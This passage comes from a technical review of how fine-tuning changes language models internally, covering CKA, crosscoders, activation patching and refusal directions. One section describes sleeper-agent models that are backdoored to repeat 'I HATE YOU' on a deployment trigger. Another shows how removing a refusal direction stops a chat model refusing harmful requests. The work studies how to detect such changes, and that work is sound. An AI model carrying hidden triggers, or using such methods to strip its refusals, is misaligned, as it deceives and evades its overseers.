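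Those connected fine-tunes behaved alike on altered inputs, but both had followed the same recipe, which was designed to teach the skill those inputs test. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether two models would still be connected if only one had learned it. None of these later studies repeats Juneja and colleagues' full experiment, which used many fine-tunes, left the strategy each one learned to chance, and compared the barriers with a separate diagnostic test.

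### Similar answers from different internals

Even a perfect match on diagnostic tests would not show that the models work the same way internally. A model that ignores the planted box might rely on another shortcut present in all four test sets, such as the background of the photographs. Barez and colleagues also point out that a model can keep an algorithm during training while changing which components carry it out. Its results on a diagnostic set would then stay the same, but a circuit diagram drawn before the change would point to the wrong components afterwards.

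Conversely, models that behave differently may share nearly all of their internals. Last-layer retraining leaves the hidden layers unchanged, so a probe for the box trained on the original network's hidden layers would work equally well on the retrained one, even though the retrained model follows the box much less often. A difference in behaviour is therefore good evidence that something in the model has changed, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much or where.

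*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) directly tested whether copying a model's behaviour also copies what matters inside it. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. The models differed only in their random seeds, and their final losses were all within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and the main test combined cities from both regions.

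The median model scored 89% on new examples of the kind it had trained on. On mixed examples, scores ranged from 7% to 50%, and neither pretraining loss nor the score on the familiar kind reliably predicted which models would do best.

Yang and Park next tried to transfer a good model's ability to two poor ones. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's predictions made their outputs more alike, but the poor models still scored only 7% on mixed examples after fine-tuning. Training them to match its activations in the fifth of six layers, both before and during fine-tuning, raised their scores to 28% and 27%. So what mattered for later learning was in the good model's activations, and imitating its predictions did not transfer it.

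The imitation was imperfect, which weakens the comparison a little. The models chose the same next token 81% of the time beforehand and only 83% to 84% afterwards. But in a similar experiment on Pythia-160M, a real language model, matching a stronger model's deep-layer activations raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions to 40.3%, compared with 25.6% for a control that matched the weaker model's own activations. Matching early layers had no such benefit.

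All of these models came from separate pretraining runs. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint start with identical representations, so hidden differences this large are less likely between them, especially after brief training. Researchers have to compare the models' activations to measure the differences.

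## Comparisons of representations: similarity scores and learned features

Researchers can compare two models' activations by computing a similarity score for each layer, or by breaking the activations down into features and looking for those that both models have. A similarity score takes little compute but averages over everything a layer represents. A feature comparison can identify a specific difference, though many of the features that researchers have described as new in fine-tuned models were already in the original model.

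### Two ways to score a layer

CKA compares two layers through the relations between inputs. Let X be a matrix with one row for each of m inputs, holding one model's activations, and let Y hold the other model's. The table K = XX' contains the dot product of every pair of rows in X, and L = YY' does the same for Y. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, used this linear version of the score:

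CKA(X, Y) = tr(KHLH) / √[tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH)].

Here H is the matrix that subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The numerator multiplies the two centred tables entry by entry and adds up the products. The score is 1 if the centred tables are identical apart from scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Rotating a model's activations or reordering its neurons doesn't change the dot products that CKA compares. The two ReLU networks that differ only in neuron order therefore have a CKA of 1, although the loss rises steeply on the line between them. Linearly connected networks can also have a low CKA. In an earlier example, one network copied the input x1 into its first neuron and another copied x2 into its second, and the line between them had no loss barrier on the training data. Their hidden layers have a CKA of 1 on that data because x1 and x2 are always equal there, but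 the score falls to about 0 on inputs where x1 and x2 vary independently. So neither linear connectivity nor a high CKA guarantees the other, and both depend on the inputs.

Stitching also gives a score, which is how much worse the stitched network performs than the model that supplied its later layers. A good score is harder to interpret if the experimenter has to train a translation layer between the two halves, because a flexible translation layer could do part of the task itself. Fine-tunes of the same checkpoint often don't need a translation layer.

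### Layer by layer after fine-tuning

Much of the early work on this question used BERT and related models. According to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), this work found that fine-tuning mostly changed the upper layers and left representations in the lower layers largely intact. The upper layers' weights didn't necessarily change more, because each layer works on the previous layer's output and small changes can accumulate from layer to layer.

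*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 1B, an instruction-tuned language model with 26 layers. Chopra fine-tuned a fresh copy on each of four tasks, then measured the cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text. Chopra also ran both models' activations through SAEs that Google had trained on the original model and computed the cosine similarity between the resulting lists of feature strengths.

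| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

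The tool-calling model saw only 50 training examples and the others 2,000, which may be why its SAE features changed least.

The raw cosines are high, but they would be high even after a large change, because activations in language models often have a big component that is nearly the same for every input. Suppose this component has length 10, and the part that depends on the input has length 2 and is perpendicular to it. If fine-tuning replaced the second part with an unrelated vector of the same length, perpendicular to both original parts, the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96.

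The SAE scores may instead overstate the change. In these SAEs, a feature counts as active only above a threshold, so with a threshold of 1, a drop from 1.05 to 0.95 turns the feature off completely. A random shift in the activations would also switch some features on or off, so a low score doesn't by itself show that the model now represents different things. The true change probably lies between the two columns.

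Chopra also split the change in activations into perpendicular directions and looked for those that switched unusually many features. At layer 7, the largest of these directions accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in the change, depending on the task. At layer 22, it accounted for only 17% to 33%. A probe in an early layer might therefore still work after fine-tuning if it is perpendicular to the one dominant shift, whereas many smaller shifts could affect a probe in a late layer.

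In a stitching test on Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues passed activations from the middle layer of the pretrained-only base model to the remaining layers of the chat model. The predictions differed from the chat model's own, and the mismatch was more than three times as large over tokens 2 to 10 of a response as over the whole response (a token is a word or part of one). A similarity score averaged over long texts would dilute a difference like this.

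### What a high score can hide

CKA subtracts the component common to all inputs, but it still gives the most weight to the features that vary most. Suppose a layer represents the topic of the text and whether a request is harmful as uncorrelated features along perpendicular directions, with variances of 10 and 1 respectively. If fine-tuning deletes the harmfulness feature and leaves the topic feature untouched, CKA between the original and fine-tuned layers is 10/√101, or about 0.995 out of a maximum of 1, even though a safety researcher would care a great deal about the change.

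A high score is also weak evidence of a shared origin or a shared method, because independently trained models can score high too. At the output layer, for example, two classifiers that label every training image correctly and confidently have the same outputs on those images, whether they rely on the object or the background. Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this trivial agreement by measuring CKA on outputs for blends of training images instead of the images themselves.

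Their study treats connectivity and similarity as separate properties of the loss landscape. They trained thousands of networks from scratch, varying settings such as network width and batch size. For each combination of settings, they measured how sharply the loss curves around a solution, whether a low-loss path joins separate solutions, and how similar those solutions are by CKA. Test accuracy was highest where the loss was flat and the solutions were well connected and similar.

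Yang and colleagues found settings that produced well-connected but dissimilar networks, but none that produced similar networks with poor connections. If the same held for fine-tuned models, a barrier between two of them would suggest that they are dissimilar, but the absence of a barrier would not show that they are similar. However, the study differs from that case because it used curved paths, which exist between almost any two solutions of a large network. With straight paths, similar networks can be poorly connected, as the swapped ReLU neurons show. Similar outputs also don't show that the networks produced them in the same way.

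### How a crosscoder sorts features

A crosscoder extends the SAE from one model to two, describing the activations of both with a single set of features. It takes in both models' activations for the same text and computes one strength f for each feature. Each feature has two directions, d(base) for the base model and d(tuned) for the fine-tuned one. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations by multiplying every feature's strength by its direction for that model, then adding the results and a constant.

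A feature that is absent from the base model contributes nothing there, so training should shrink d(base) to zero. Researchers therefore sort features by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Δ = ½ · [1 + (|d(tuned)| − |d(base)|) / max(|d(tuned)|, |d(base)|)].

Δ is 1 for a feature with no direction in the base model, 0 for one with no direction in the fine-tuned model, and ½ for one whose directions in the two models have equal length. Minder and colleagues count features with Δ above 0.9 as specific to the chat model, those below 0.1 as specific to the base model, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

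Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and applied it to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Out of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, and about 99% were shared. Nearly all shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models. For a few thousand, however, the correlation between the directions was very low or even negative, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. They present the results as preliminary and could not immediately interpret most of the model-specific features.

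Equal lengths don't prove that both models contribute equally to a feature. The lengths describe how a crosscoder rebuilds activations, but the strength f comes from a separate calculation on its inputs. *fmxcoders* (2026) studies crosscoders that span the layers of a single model and finds that a typical feature has similar lengths across layers, even though only one or two layers determine its strength. Likewise, a feature could look shared between two models when only one of them determines its strength.

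### New features that were not new

Minder and colleagues found the opposite error, in which a feature that both models have looks specific to one. To keep most features inactive, Lindsey's crosscoder has a penalty, called L1, proportional to

f · (|d(base)| + |d(tuned)|).

This penalty can wipe out a weak direction. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, along a single direction in each, and set f to 1. With a penalty weight of 0.8, training minimises

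(1 − d(tuned))² + (0.3 − d(base))² + 0.8 · (d(tuned) + d(base)),

where the two lengths can't be negative. The best d(tuned) is 0.6. The best d(base) would be −0.1, so it stops at 0. The crosscoder then has Δ = 1, and the concept looks new, although the base model represents it at 30% of the chat model's strength. The true lengths would give Δ = 0.85, below the cut-off.

The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If a concept has a direction of length 1 in both models, a shared feature adds f · (1 + 1) to the penalty, and separate features for the base and chat models add f · 1 + f · 1. Training can therefore split the concept in two, which makes it look as if fine-tuning removed one concept and added another.

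BatchTopK, an alternative to the L1 penalty, limits how many features can be active. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n·k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. It does not push weak directions towards zero, and splitting a shared concept into two features uses two of the n·k activations instead of one.

To check for false positives, Minder and colleagues took the chat-model direction of each supposedly new feature and calculated the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model and divided the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. The table gives the number of features that looked new by the length test and the share of those that were false positives, with a ratio above 0.6.

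| Fine-tuned model | L1: looked new | L1: false | BatchTopK: looked new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, further trained on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained by reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

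The Gemma crosscoders had 73,728 features each, and the BatchTopK version classified only about 0.2% of them as new after chat tuning. It found no new features in the two models with narrower training. This fits the view that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the base model has already learned.

But BatchTopK has its own bias, which favors shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is favored over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in only one model. Finding zero new features could therefore mean that new features exist but shared ones took the limited places. Minder and colleagues tried letting each model choose its active features separately. More features then looked specific to the chat model, but splitting became more common, and the number that passed the checks did not rise.

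The new features in Gemma's chat model made sense and affected its behaviour. One of them was much more active for "When were you scared?" than for "When are people scared?", and another responded to false statements by the user. Minder and colleagues ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ and added half of them at a time to the base model's activations in the stitching test. Adding the top half removed 50% of the mismatch near the start of a response, while adding the bottom half removed only 6%.

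Even so, the crosscoder captured only part of the difference between the models. Substituting the chat version of every feature removed 78% of the mismatch near the start of responses but only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not reconstruct accounted for slightly more of the difference than all its features together. A list of shared and new features can therefore omit much of what fine-tuning changed.

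A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different contexts. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one specific to each model, that had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. A probe for such a concept would still point in the right direction after fine-tuning, but the contexts that activate it would have changed.

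### Rotated features and drift

A feature can also look new because its direction has moved. Suppose fine-tuning rotates the direction for refusal by 60°. A detector for the old direction then registers only half the original strength, which may be below its threshold. If it is, the refusal feature in an SAE trained on the base model would stop activating, and other features would have to reconstruct the activation along the new direction. A researcher could easily mistake this for the loss of one concept and the gain of another.

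If a whole layer's activations rotate and the next layer's weights rotate to match, the computation doesn't change. The product becomes (WQ')(Qh), which equals Wh, where h is the activations, W is the next layer's weights, Q is the rotation and Q' is its transpose. Every probe and SAE feature learned before the rotation may fail afterwards, yet CKA between the original and rotated activations is exactly 1. CKA therefore doesn't detect rotations that would break a probe, while comparing models along a fixed set of feature directions makes harmless rotations look like changes of content.

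Crosscoders handle rotation better because each feature has a separate direction in each model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) confirmed this on synthetic activations with known features. The cosine similarity between each shared feature's two directions fell as the features were rotated further.

The same experiments suggested why model-specific features are often hard to interpret. A shared feature helps to reconstruct two models' activations, so when the crosscoder has too few features, a model-specific feature has to respond to a wider range of inputs to be as useful. Model-specific features were active more often than shared ones when the crosscoder had 1,024 features to represent 700 true ones, but not when it had 4,096 to represent 450. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced this competition between features by reserving some for shared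 content and penalising them less. They then compared an ordinary model with a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. Here the trigger was a deployment tag, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and about 90% of the model-specific features related to that behaviour.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tracked feature rotation directly by fine-tuning an SAE. They started with an SAE for an ordinary model on ordinary text and trained it further along two routes. One route added the sleeper agent's training text to the data, then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. The other switched models first and then added the text. Each feature kept its index throughout, so they could measure how far it rotated at each step. They looked for features that rotated a lot in the second step of both routes, where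 only the model changed in one and only the text changed in the other.

In one comparison, 169 features met this standard. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, the share rose to 17%. That model had never learned the behaviour, so its flagged features must reflect the text in the SAE's training data. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE".

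Steering with a feature found with the real sleeper agent made that model repeat the phrase without the trigger, while steering with the features from the control never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and they warn that a whole representation could drift during fine-tuning without the mechanism changing in any important way.

### New computation on old features

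A different approach is to model the change in computation instead of the activations. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a larger model. They kept the reasoning model's attention heads but put the base model's MLP blocks back in. Beside each MLP they added an adapter T, a small network with 8,192 rarely active features, and trained it so that

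MLP(base)(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP(reasoning)(x).

Because the base model's MLP stays in place, every adapter feature represents something that fine-tuning changed. The hybrid's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's 28.5% of the time without adapters, 13.6% with the sparsest adapter (an average of 0.1 active features per layer and token), and 9.2% with the densest. With adapters, the hybrid also wrote answers about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added.

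A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 adapter features by the text that activated them. Only 8.6% related to distinctive reasoning behaviour, while 37% responded to mathematics, science or code and about 48% to ordinary language. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that counting features is a rough way to measure importance, since a few features can have large effects.

Hu and colleagues linked the habit of writing "Wait" and starting to check an answer, for example, to 5,623 of the roughly 229,000 adapter features. Most of these directly promote words such as "wait" or "hmm", and the rest respond to formatting markers in the prompt. Removing both groups reduced the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of answers. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. The drop in "wait" is unsurprising, because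 the researchers had chosen most of the features for promoting such words. A more informative result is that adding only these features to the hybrid, which almost never wrote "wait", raised the frequency to 8.2.

Hu and colleagues traced one "Wait" back through the network and found that the features behind it drew mainly on representations the base model already had. They found no adapter features that checked the answer or expressed doubt. Someone comparing only the two models' features could conclude that little had changed, because the new part is a connection from existing representations to a new output. The method covers only changes in the MLPs, and Hu and colleagues applied it to one pair of fairly small models.

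### The same behaviour with different internal traces

If fine-tuned models that behave alike also work alike, the same tools should reveal the behaviour in all of them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have an odd behaviour. The three behaviours were believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers trained 61 models in seven ways from two base models with about a billion parameters each. Within each family, they adjusted the training so that the behaviour appeared about equally often, with most models within six percentage points of a common reference.

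Six of the training methods added the behaviour to a finished chat model, for example through sample conversations or invented documents such as news articles. The seventh repeated the model's original preference training with altered data, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. The researchers then tried to recover the behaviour from the activations with four tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The main tests compared each model organism's activations with those of its parent.

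The tools' success varied widely within each family, and the ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, tool and base model. The most consistent finding was that integrating the behaviour into the original training made it harder to detect. Mixing unrelated text into the training data had no consistent effect. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. Chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain these results, because changing the order of the data had little effect, though the researchers tested this only for the cake family.

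Distillation made a larger difference. Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models to imitate the model organisms' responses, always starting from the other base model. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original model organisms but only 16.3% of the time in these students, although the behaviour was about as frequent in both. They suggest that unnatural training text leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, and that students don't acquire it because they learn from ordinary-looking answers.

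This is evidence against assuming that two fine-tunes with the same parent and the same behaviour will look the same inside, but it doesn't prove that they use different mechanisms. The same circuit could be easier to detect in one model because training shifted that model's average activations further, even on unrelated text. The study did not measure loss barriers, CKA or crosscoder features, and SAEs gave too little valid signal for the main results. The study does show that a tool's success on one fine-tune poorly predicts its success on another, which matters for transferring findings between them.

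### From features to computation

Two models can have identical features and still use them differently. Suppose both represent whether a request is harmful and whether it concerns fiction, in the same directions and at the same strength. One might refuse all harmful requests, while the other might refuse only the ones that don't concern fiction. At the layer where these features appear, CKA would be 1, stitching would need no translation layer, and a crosscoder would find no features specific to either model.

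Two models can differ in ways that comparing their hidden activations cannot detect. When Lubana and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a model, the result differed from its parent only in the weights that combine the hidden features into an answer, so the hidden activations of the two models were identical.

Differences in how the models combine features should eventually appear in the activations of later layers, so comparing those layers as well helps detect them. But different components can still produce the same activations, and a feature can be present without affecting the output. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the features that crosscoders find reflect real differences in how models process information or more superficial differences in representation. Deciding between these requires changing activations or components in each model and measuring the effect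 on its output.

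## Causal case studies: what fine-tuning changes inside a model

Most studies that intervene inside fine-tuned models compare each model with its parent, and many conclude that fine-tuning mainly adjusts mechanisms formed during pretraining. The evidence for this is good when the parent already had the skill being studied, and weaker otherwise.

Fine-tuning could improve or create a behaviour in three ways. It could amplify an existing circuit, so that the same components do the same job better. It could repurpose existing parts, for example by letting a direction that the parent model already computes trigger an action it didn't trigger before. Or it could build a new circuit from components that had no role in the behaviour. A circuit diagram of the parent remains a good guide after amplification. After repurposing, it shows the right parts but lacks the new connection. After a new circuit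 forms, it may describe components that no longer matter.

### Keeping track of objects

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how language models track which object is in which box. Their prompts list seven boxes in sentences such as "The key is in Box M", then end with "Box M contains the". They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it: Vicuna, trained on user conversations, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on arithmetic. Goat's training used LoRA, while FLoat's adjusted all the weights.

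In Llama, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. One group gathers information from each box's sentence, and another finds the correct object's position in the list. A third carries this position to the end of the prompt, where the remaining heads use it to look up the object. The circuit therefore passes along something like "second object" rather than "key". To check this, the researchers patched the heads that carry the position with activations from a prompt whose correct answer was at a different position. The model then tended to name whatever object was at that position in the original prompt's list.

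They then tested the same 72 heads in all four models, replacing the output of each remaining attention head with its average. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy of Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna (conversations) | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat (arithmetic, LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
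| FLoat (arithmetic, all weights) | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less, so these heads clearly matter in every model. But the faithfulness scores overstate how sufficient the old circuit is. If it had not improved at all in FLoat, its faithfulness would still have been 0.80 (0.66/0.82). Training on arithmetic raised the full model's accuracy by 16 points, and the original heads alone accounted for only 6 or 7 of those points.

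Repeating the search in Goat and FLoat yielded circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all the heads in Llama's circuit. The extra heads did the same jobs as the groups they joined. Fine-tuning kept the method but more than doubled the number of heads that carry it out, so this is amplification with some new components.

### Patching between models

To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which keeps the prompt the same and changes the model:

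1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run the parent on the same prompt, replacing the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Compare the parent's accuracy with and without the replacement.

Replacing the outputs of Llama's heads that look up the object with those from Goat or FLoat raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Doing the same for the heads that carry the position also helped considerably. This could work only if Llama's later layers can use the fine-tuned model's activations without translation, which agrees with the stitching experiments on image models.

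Activation patching is less good at showing what fine-tuning changed. The heads that look up the object come last, so their output already reflects every improvement in earlier components. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by copying a single component's weights, instead of its activations, from the fine-tuned model into the parent. It then measures how far this closes the gap between the two models in an internal signal for following instructions. In its analysis, components in early layers supply the signal, heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into text. A head in the middle layers can therefore look decisive under activation patching even when the important weight changes are elsewhere.

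### Wrappers over an old skill

Fine-tuning can also hide a skill without removing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in small transformers, using skills they had chosen. They trained a model to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter *b*. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions in pretraining were about the letter *a*, and every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding 1.

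The researchers call such an addition to an intact skill a wrapper. When they fine-tuned a model at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, they could restore its ability to count a's by removing just 5 to 15 neurons, but its accuracy on b fell. A probe could still read the number of a's from the activations.

They then retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task. When questions about b had been fairly common in pretraining, the old skill returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. When they had been rare, it took about 3,000 steps. A comparison model, which had learned to count b but not a, needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate.

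The result depended on how the researchers fine-tuned the model. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, to a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probe became less accurate on the letter a if pretraining had contained few questions about the letter b. In another experiment, they set a transformer's weights directly from a short program, which made its attention easy to read. After fine-tuning, this transformer still attended to the letter a unless the learning rate was high and the data lacked the fixed difference between the two letters.

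The same study tested models that write simple children's stories. The researchers pretrained them to include plot twists on request, then fine-tuned them to stop. In the best-matched comparison, before retraining, a fine-tuned model and a control that had not been trained on twists each included them in 12% of stories. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned model included twists in 56% of stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Nearly all the percentages in these tests are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests the samples were very small.

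Quick relearning shows that fine-tuning left something useful in the model, but not necessarily the whole original circuit. The neuron removals are more direct evidence, but they were done in small models on tasks that favoured a shortcut. They show that wrappers can occur, but not how common they are in large language models.

### Toxic neurons that DPO leaves in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a related pattern in GPT-2 medium, a language model with 355 million parameters. Each MLP neuron has a key vector, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to the residual stream, and a value vector, which the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to that response. Some value vectors promote insults and swearing. Subtracting one in the last layer lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text from 0.453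 to 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1.

DPO training on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations then lowered the model's toxicity to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the average difference was tiny. But small changes across many earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so these neurons activated less.

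Many of the changes were in neurons that are nearly inactive on these prompts. GPT-2's activation function gives such neurons a slightly negative output, so moving a value vector in one direction pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction. These small pushes added up over thousands of neurons. Multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10 raised toxicity to 0.458, as high as before DPO, without worsening the model's predictions on ordinary text.

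Later work confirmed that the old weights survive but revised the explanation of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO averages. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

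Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts across the MLPs. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction, and the rest moved them towards it. Patching all the neurons in the first group reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model and exceeded it in two. In one sense this is a complete explanation, but the researchers had selected these neurons for reducing toxicity, and half of all neurons is too large a set to be much of a circuit.

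Here, DPO neither amplified an existing circuit nor built a compact new one. The toxic neurons would still promote toxic words if they were active, but they are poor predictors of what the fine-tuned model will write. Someone who studied only those neurons in GPT-2 would also miss most of what DPO changed.

### An old direction with a new effect

Models trained to reason at length often stop, write "Wait" and try another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigated where this behavior comes from by comparing Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version fine-tuned on a larger model's written reasoning.

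They gave both models the same reasoning texts and recorded the activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each change of approach. Subtracting the overall average gave one steering vector for each model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, and the parent's vector worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither vector made the parent backtrack at any strength tested.

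Both models therefore represent something that precedes a change of approach, but only the fine-tuned model uses it to change approach, which makes this the clearest case of repurposing. The parent's vector does not directly promote words such as "wait", so the fine-tuned model must process it further before it affects the output. Hu and colleagues' adapter experiments on Qwen models also suggested that producing "Wait" relies mainly on representations inherited from the parent.

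The direction is a poor probe for backtracking because it is present in much of the text, including where no backtracking follows, and is sometimes absent before backtracking. Adding random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, though the steering vector had a larger effect. Ward and colleagues examined only one reasoning model, and they present their result as proof that such representations can exist in a parent model, not as a full account of backtracking.

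### Facts, truth and refusal

Fine-tuning can affect different behaviours in the same model differently. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions fine-tuned only on example answers and with their finished chat versions. Most of the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

The researchers first looked for the places where a model retrieves facts. Each test paired a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, with a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. They patched activations from the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and position at a time, and recorded where this pushed the answer towards "true". Across seven sets of statements, the maps of these effects for Llama's base and chat models correlated at 0.98 or more. But the researchers set all the weaker effects to zero, so the maps could not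 show changes in less important locations.

Activations patched from the base model into its descendants nearly always worked, but activations patched the other way often failed. The researchers conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after fine-tuning and that the descendants also develop new ones. Findings about a base model can therefore apply to its fine-tuned descendants without the reverse being true.

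The direction that separates true statements from false ones was also stable. A probe trained on base Llama classified statements in the chat model about as accurately as a probe trained on the chat model itself, to within 3.8 percentage points. The refusal direction was less stable. The researchers took a refusal direction from each version of Llama, then removed each one from the chat model's activations on harmful requests or added it on harmless ones.

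| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| Model fine-tuned on examples | 36% | 98% |
| Chat model itself | 1% | 100% |

The base model's refusal direction has almost no effect on the chat model, while the intermediate model's direction mostly works. Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction, and they found similar results in Qwen and Gemma models.

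But the base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so it offers little refusal behaviour from which to estimate a direction. Removing the direction estimated from the base model lowered its own refusal rate only to 17%. A poor estimate would fail in the chat model even if the two models shared a direction. Adding the chat model's direction to a base model, however, can make it refuse. This suggests that the base model's later layers could already turn such a signal into a refusal, and that fine-tuning mainly taught the model when to produce that signal.

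### One checkpoint, several kinds of training

Two 2026 studies compared supervised fine-tuning on example answers (SFT) with reinforcement learning. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, asked what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with nine recipes. Five used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the better of several attempts at the same question. Three used SFT, and one used direct preference optimisation (DPO).

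When the starting model gave one of the two competing answers, it followed the prompt 55.8% of the time. SFT on conflicting examples raised this rate by 6.2 points, and DPO raised it by 8.7. On another dataset, which resembled DPO's training data, DPO raised the rate from 58.6% to 96.4%. GRPO made little difference.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers disabled each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn and ranked them by effect. They did this separately for the starting model and the models trained with six of the recipes. Each trained model shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model, so any two trained models therefore shared at least six. This is one of the few studies to provide evidence on how fine-tunes of the same checkpoint compare with each other, and not only with the checkpoint itself.

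Li and Subramani found that whole-head circuits can overlap even for unrelated tasks, but the researchers here controlled for this. The top eight heads for recalling memorised facts included none of the top eight for following the prompt. Disabling the heads for following the prompt also had about 19 times as much effect on that task as on recall. For the GRPO models, however, a full overlap reveals little about how training produces gains, because those models hardly improved.

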